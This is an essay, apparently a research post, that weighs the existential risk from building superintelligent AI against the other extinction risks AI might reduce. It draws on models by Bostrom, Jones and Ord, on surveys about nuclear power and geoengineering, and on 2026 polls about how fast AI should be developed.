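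In the rescue argument, survival itself is the benefit. Suppose the technology would cut the background risk from 30 to 10 per cent. If its own risk is *a*, humanity's chance of survival with it is (1 − *a*) × 90 per cent. This is better than the 70 per cent chance without it as long as *a* is below about 22 per cent. In general, if the background risk is *b* without the technology and *c* with it, the technology improves the chance of survival when *a* < (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

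| Background risk without the technology (%) | Background risk with it (%) | Highest acceptable risk from the technology itself (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 30 | 20 | 12.5 |
| 30 | 10 | 22 |
| 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 60 | 50 | 20 |
| 90 | 80 | 50 |

Pessimism makes a difference when the technology reduces the other risks. If it cuts the background risk of extinction by ten percentage points, someone who starts at 30 per cent can justify accepting a 12.5 per cent chance that the technology itself causes extinction, while someone who starts at 90 per cent can justify accepting a 50 per cent chance.

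The condition counts only whether humanity reaches the end of the century, so it understates the harm from a technology whose danger comes at the start. If the 30 per cent risk is spread evenly over the century, humanity can expect about 84 more years in that time. A technology that might kill everyone on its first day, but otherwise cuts the risk to 10 per cent, raises that figure only if its first-day risk is below about 11 per cent, half the earlier limit.

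*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) argues that the longer dangerous biotechnology spreads, the less extra risk a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) can add. At the extreme, one capable fanatic with a virus could make superintelligence irrelevant to humanity's future. The paper concludes that biotechnology deserves the attention, and that working on superintelligence instead could itself be an existential threat. It gives AI a lower priority because another danger may doom us anyway, but it doesn't conclude that we should go ahead and build superintelligence.

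*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents a version of the rescue argument as an objection to its own case for preparing early. The objection is that people need only prepare for alignment now, because they can use an aligned superintelligence, one that does what its makers intend, to solve their other problems. This depends on alignment succeeding, since an unaligned superintelligence would not rescue anyone.

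### How long to wait for the operation

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom made a distinction between "state risks" and "step risks" that is useful to the rescue argument. A state risk lasts as long as the world stays in a certain condition, so the total risk grows over time. Nuclear war is one, because it could happen in any year in which countries have nuclear weapons. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as the creation of superintelligence, and ends when the transition is over. If superintelligence would end many state risks, each year of delay leaves people exposed to them for longer.

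Even when other catastrophes threaten, delaying a risky technology is worthwhile if it is becoming safer quickly enough. Suppose AI would have a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone if launched this year, and a 9 per cent chance if launched next year. Waiting raises the chance of surviving the launch from 90 to 91 per cent, a proportional gain of 1.1 per cent. It therefore improves humanity's prospects unless the chance of something else ending humanity in the meantime is above 1.1 per cent. In a minimal model by Binder (2021), which Bostrom summarises, the best time to launch is when the proportional gain in safety from waiting has fallen to match the background risk.

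Toby Ord estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, including from AI, which is about 0.2 per cent a year if spread evenly. At that rate, delaying AI would be worthwhile if each year of safety work cut the risk from AI by at least 0.2 percentage points.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that launching AGI with a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It also finds that selfish people who value their own survival should gamble more. Sharing safety techniques could sometimes increase the danger, because a company head who would hold back at a risk of 40 per cent might launch if the techniques reduced it to 20 per cent.

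Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes a much more detailed case for building superintelligence fairly soon. He compares doing so to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal heart condition, where the patient might do well to wait for a better surgeon but can't wait forever. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

The paper considers only the interests of people alive now. In its simplest model, they live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. Launching at once gives people more expected life than never launching if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone. This is true for any *x* below 97 per cent. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the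 limit would be 33 per cent.

These limits are so high partly because they come from comparing launching now with never launching. When Bostrom lets the launch date vary, the best delay is usually between zero and a few years, but longer if AI starts out very dangerous and safety improves slowly. He favours moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before using it fully, because researchers would learn most about its safety once they could test it.

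This argument depends almost entirely on deaths from old age. Bostrom's model assumes a "background" death rate of one in forty a year, and few of those deaths come from nuclear war or pandemics. If superintelligence had no effect on ageing and only removed an extinction risk of 0.2 per cent a year, average remaining life would rise from 37 to 40 years. That gain would justify a risk from AI of about 7 per cent, not 97. Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument is therefore not accepting AI mainly because of other extinction threats.

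The choice to count only living people matters just as much. Bostrom's earlier work showed that very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely, since future generations have far more at stake than we do. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that the paper leaves out important considerations and can't show which timing is best overall. This did not satisfy the mathematician Haggstrom, who in *Full speed ahead* calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58 and thinks the race towards superintelligence may kill him before he reaches 65.

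### How much extinction risk economic growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes everyone 10 per cent richer for each year it runs, but has a 1 per cent chance each year of ending humanity. He asks how long people should let it run.

Jones's answer depends on the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American this is about 6, since people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. The AI is worth running until this value reaches the ratio of annual growth to annual risk, which is 10 when growth is 10 per cent and risk is 1 per cent. The value rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less use for extra money. If the annual risk were 2 per cent, the ratio would be 5, which Americans already exceed, so they should never switch the AI on.

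With the 1 per cent annual risk, the stopping point depends on how quickly extra money adds less to welfare as people get richer. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to welfare ("log utility"), people should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one in three chance of extinction. If the value of extra money falls somewhat faster, as many economists assume, they should stop after four and a half years, with 57 per cent more income and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. Jones says that his annual risks are made up, so the contrast between these results matters more than either result.

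In a second model, the danger comes all at once when people adopt the AI. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking. In one column, AI only raises economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year. In the other, it also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| How quickly extra money loses its value (risk aversion, γ) | Faster growth only (%) | Faster growth and half the death rate (%) |
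|---|---|---|
| Slowly (1.01) | 35 | 57 |
| Faster (2) | 4.9 | 29 |
| Faster still (3) | 1.9 | 26.5 |

Unless extra money loses its value slowly as people get richer, even infinite wealth would not justify much of a gamble. When γ, which measures how quickly that value falls, is 2, infinite wealth raises the highest acceptable risk only from 4.9 to 7.1 per cent. Longer lives justify a far larger gamble because, as Jones puts it, lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". People would be accepting one risk of death to reduce others, rather than risking their lives to get richer.

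Jones doesn't model nuclear war or pandemics, but the same arithmetic would apply to them. Halving the death rate removes half a percentage point of risk a year, whether AI does this by curing cancer or by preventing wars. But for AI to achieve the same reduction only by removing other extinction threats, those threats would have to pose a risk of half a percentage point a year, or about 39 per cent a century. That is more than double Ord's figure for all threats together.

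How much risk a person should accept also depends on how bad they think extinction is. Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and notes that many people would disagree. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths should accept less risk than the table allows.

He adds that it may be best to delay using AI until the risk has fallen as far as it can. In a post also called *'The AI Dilemma'*, Houlden extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code and found that pausing was the best choice under some of the post's assumptions.

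### Why the bargain may be worse than it looks

The rescue argument is weaker if the threats it invokes are unlikely, and the public may greatly overestimate some of them. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 22 per cent of Americans picked an asteroid as one of the likeliest causes of extinction. *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023), by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites Ord's estimate of about one in a million for that risk. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord also estimates the existential risk over the next century at about one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change. On these figures, an AI that eliminated both of these threats, which are the public's leading fears, would justify only about a 0.2 per cent risk from the AI itself.

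Ord is much more worried about engineered pandemics. But he puts the risk from AI alone at one in ten and the total at one in six, which leaves about 7 per cent for everything else if the risks are independent. On his figures, AI would fail the acceptance condition even if it removed every other threat, because it would add a 10 per cent risk to remove a 7 per cent one. In the study by Coleman and colleagues, the median American put the chance of extinction this century from all causes at 5 per cent. On that estimate, removing other threats could not justify a technology that carried a risk above 5 per cent.

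A defender of the rescue argument could reply that superintelligence would protect humanity for longer than a century. A 7 per cent risk per century adds up to nearly 14 per cent over two centuries, which would be enough to justify the bargain. This is a fair point, but someone who cares about survival over centuries can also wait a few decades for safer AI.

AI may also make the other threats worse. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that some experts found it hard to imagine a catastrophe in which AI played no part. Others, who attributed less of the total risk to AI, thought the main dangers without AI were substantial on their own. Only the second group can treat the background risk as something AI reduces, because the first group already counts much of it as risk from AI.

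The highest acceptable risk from AI itself depends heavily on how AI would affect the risk from other catastrophes. If AI were certain to cut that background risk from 30 to 10 per cent, the limit would be 22 per cent. But if AI were equally likely to cut the background risk to 10 per cent or, by helping people make weapons, to raise it to 45, the average background risk would be 27.5 per cent and the limit would fall to about 3 per cent.

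Bostrom agrees that the world could become more dangerous just before superintelligence arrives, for instance because less capable systems spread the ability to make bioweapons or set off a major war. He takes this as a reason for a shorter pause, since superintelligence might provide a defence. This makes sense if people already face such weapons, but if they can still avoid building the systems that would spread the ability to make them, the same danger is a reason to stop AI development earlier.

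A technology that is worth its risk now may be worth much more after a delay. Suppose an AI would cut the risk of extinction from other causes from 30 per cent a century to 10, and that its own risk is 20 per cent now but would be 5 per cent after ten years of safety work. Humanity's chance of surviving the century is 70 per cent if the AI is never built and 72 per cent if it is built now, so building it now is better than never building it. Waiting ten years raises the chance to 83 per cent, even counting the risk of another catastrophe during the wait.

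McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the other risks combined, and tends to increase it if the others are larger. People who are terrified of nuclear war therefore have a coherent reason to want superintelligence sooner if they are only mildly worried about AI, but not if they are equally terrified of it.

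All of this assumes people can use the delay well. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Some countries might cheat, or work might move into secret military programmes. Hardware might keep improving, so that AI advanced explosively once the pause ended. A temporary pause might also turn into a permanent ban, which would lose the benefits the pause was supposed to preserve.

### Nuclear power as a lesser evil

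Researchers understand better how people handle such trade-offs when the technology is nuclear power. In the 2000s the British government began to present nuclear power as a way to limit climate change. Many people had feared the two separately, and were now being asked to accept one to reduce the other.

*Reframing nuclear power in the UK energy debate* (Bickerstaff et al., 2008) combined a national survey with focus groups. When participants discussed nuclear power alongside climate change, many reconsidered their position, and some who disliked nuclear power came to tolerate it. The researchers called this "reluctant acceptance".

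Pidgeon and colleagues (2008) found the same reluctance in a survey of about 1,500 British people, reported in *Climate change or nuclear power—No thanks!* More people would accept nuclear power if they believed it would help against climate change, but very few preferred it to renewable energy when given the choice. As the title suggests, many people didn't accept that they had to choose between the two dangers.

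Looking for a safer remedy is a sensible response to a risk-risk trade-off, but the acceptance condition above leaves this out because it only compares a risky technology with doing nothing. If a safer remedy would reduce the background risk just as well, the risky technology may be a bad choice even though it is better than doing nothing. Someone who hears that AI could prevent pandemics might ask whether better vaccines and ventilation could do it instead.

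*Nuclear power, climate change and energy security* (Corner and colleagues, 2011) surveyed 1,822 people in Britain. Those who worried more about climate change were generally less likely to favour nuclear power, as one would expect if environmentalists tend to dislike both. They were more likely, however, to agree with statements that they disliked nuclear power but would accept it. Corner and colleagues concluded that concern about the climate increases acceptance only after people have run out of options they prefer.

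The same fear of another catastrophe can seem to increase or reduce acceptance of a risky technology, depending on whether a pollster asks people what they favour or what they would put up with. Polls on AI mostly ask what people favour, so they could miss anyone who would grudgingly accept advanced AI as a defence against something worse.

Reluctant acceptance also seems easy to lose. *Nuclear power in Australia* (Bird and colleagues, 2014) compared surveys from 2010 and 2012. In 2010, more people were willing than unwilling to accept nuclear power if it would help tackle climate change. In 2012, after the Fukushima accident, more were unwilling. Climate change had not become less serious in those two years, so the shift probably came from how people saw the danger of nuclear power itself.

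These studies of nuclear power and climate change show how people trade one serious danger for another, not how they trade extinction risks, because nuclear power can't end the human species and few people expect climate change to do so within a few years. The studies also test only the rescue argument, that people should accept a risky technology because it could help prevent another catastrophe. Nobody asked participants whether they would mind a nuclear accident less if climate change was going to ruin everything anyway.

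### Dimming the sun

Solar geoengineering is a closer parallel to accepting AI because it might reduce other threats, since geoengineering is also a untested technology that could itself do harm worldwide. The best-known proposal is to spray tiny particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight. This would cool the planet, but it might disrupt rainfall, and temperatures would rise quickly if the spraying suddenly stopped.

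For *Public perceptions and support of climate intervention technologies across the Global North and Global South*, Baum and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 30,000 people in 30 countries. People in poorer countries supported climate intervention technologies more than people in richer ones did. They felt more vulnerable to climate change and saw it as more urgent, which helped to explain the difference, especially for solar geoengineering. Their younger age also helped to explain it. But they were also more concerned that the technologies would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

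The greater support in poorer countries fits the rescue argument well. People who feel most threatened by the climate have the most to gain from cooling it, much as a sicker patient has more reason to accept a risky operation. But a survey can't show that the fear caused the support, because countries differ in many other ways, including how much their people trust new technology.

Geoengineering treats the danger that its supporters fear, so these results are not evidence about fear in general. If a feeling of doom made people reckless, we would expect people who fear nuclear war to be keener on geoengineering, but the survey doesn't show this. Similarly, in the survey by Billet and colleagues, people tended to tolerate more risk if they thought that the end of the world would be good or that they could influence it.

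### What people want from AI companies

Two polls from September 2026 found that Americans are alarmed about AI and want it to develop more slowly, though only a minority want to stop it. In the first, the research firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. It found that 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, including 17 per cent who thought it almost certain and 20 per cent who saw a significant risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

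When the same poll offered two views of what to do next, 48 per cent thought that AI is already "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 per cent wanted it to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. According to The Blaze, 22 per cent answered "don't know".

In the second poll, the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73 per cent of adults were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival. Eighty-six per cent favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent were against it. Given four options for the pace of AI development, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent chose slowing down.

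Politico's question had no middle option, so people who would have liked companies to slow down had to choose between pausing and continuing. That may be why 48 per cent favoured a pause in one poll and only 30 per cent favoured stopping in the other. Wording can also raise the figure. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, reports that 64 per cent wanted an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe, a condition that is hard to object to.

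Slowing down is the popular position in other polls too. In October, 64 per cent of Americans told the Associated Press-NORC Center that AI is developing too fast, and only 8 per cent said too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). People who believe that AI will save humanity from other dangers should mostly be among the 8 per cent, unless they also think that waiting would make AI much safer.

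The reasons people give for continuing to develop AI have little to do with other extinction threats. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought that the United States needs AI to compete and must develop it faster than China, and people also hoped for medical breakthroughs. The hope for cures resembles Bostrom's argument, which emphasizes disease and old age. The wish to stay ahead of China also trades one risk against another, but people can fear losing that race without expecting the loss to cause human extinction.

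Not many Americans seem to think of AI mainly as protection against malicious people. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents doing so by themselves, while 33 per cent said the opposite. The larger group sees AI as making an existing danger worse.

Differences between the parties offer a rough test of whether fear of other threats makes people accept AI. Democrats are far more likely than Republicans to expect extinction from climate change. If expecting one catastrophe made people more willing to accept the risks of AI, Democrats should be more likely to want its development to continue. But in the Politico poll, only 28 per cent of people who voted for the Democratic candidate, Kamala Harris, in 2024 wanted it to continue, compared with 40 per cent of Donald Trump's voters. Fifty-eight per cent of Harris voters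 and 44 per cent of Trump voters wanted a pause.

Young people show the same pattern. They fear extinction in general, including from climate change, more than older people do, and in the October poll, people under 30 were also more concerned than those over 60 about the speed of AI development.

This is weak evidence, because Democrats and Republicans differ in many other ways. President Trump opposes slowing AI down, which probably influences his voters. Democrats also care more about limiting AI's damage to the environment, so some may see AI as another cause of climate change. They were already somewhat more likely than Republicans to see a risk from AI, which is a reason to want a pause whatever they think of the climate. Still, if fear of climate change makes people more willing to take a risk on AI, the effect isn't strong enough to outweigh these differences.

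### How much AI risk people would accept

Polls on the pace of AI don't include a trade-off between risks and benefits, but a 2025 survey of 933 Australians did. Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that half of them would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending people's lives by 20 years.

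The Australians' answer is very cautious. In Bostrom's simplest model, people with 40 years left should accept a risk of up to 33 per cent to gain another 20. The Australians had an almost identical offer that also included an end to climate change, yet half refused it at a risk of 1 per cent. Their limit is also below the estimates of forecasters cited by Noetel, who put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2 and 12 per cent.

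People who refused the technology may have had good reasons. Only 23 per cent of Australians in the survey trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and someone who distrusts these companies may doubt both the promised benefits and the stated risk. Others may refuse on principle to gamble with humanity, or may value its future far more than extra years of their own lives. Zero-risk bias could also lead people to reject a risk as low as 1 per cent.

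Many Australians also seem to think they can have the benefits of advanced AI later. Eighty per cent would support delaying it by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.

If "catastrophe" means extinction, the ten-year delay improves humanity's chance of survival unless the other threats pose a risk of more than about 0.46 per cent a year, or 37 per cent a century. Few people expect a risk that high. The case for delay is less clear for people who care only about those alive today. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, which over ten years comes to about 620 million, or nearly 8 per cent of humanity. The delay would reduce expected deaths from AI by only 4.5 per cent of humanity. A superintelligence could not prevent all of those 620 million deaths, but if it could prevent more than about three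 in five, the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented. The large majority for waiting suggests that most Australians either doubt that AI would bring cures that save so many people or don't judge the question by counting deaths.

The Australian offer promised everyone both a solution to climate change and extra years, so we can't tell which mattered more to those who didn't refuse. Noetel does not report varying how dangerous climate change was, or comparing people who feared it with people who didn't, so we also can't tell from the responses how fear of climate change affects what people accept.

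An experiment could test this fairly easily. Participants would consider an AI with a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity and some modest benefit, such as higher incomes. The experimenter would tell half of them that other threats pose a 5 per cent risk of extinction this century, and the other half that the risk is 30 per cent. Within each half, some would learn that the AI would leave that risk unchanged, and others that it would cut it by two-thirds.

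If the other threats are at 30 per cent and AI doesn't reduce them, AI lowers the chance of survival from 70 to 66.5 per cent. If it cuts them to 10 per cent, it raises the chance to 85.5 per cent, and anyone who follows the arithmetic should accept it even without the extra income. In the two groups for whom AI offers no protection, if people accepted it more readily when the other threats were at 30 per cent than when they were at 5, they would be reasoning that humanity is doomed anyway. AI reduces the chance of survival by only about 1.3 points less when the other threats are at 30 per cent, so a large difference between the groups' answers would mean that people were discounting the danger far more than the numbers justify.
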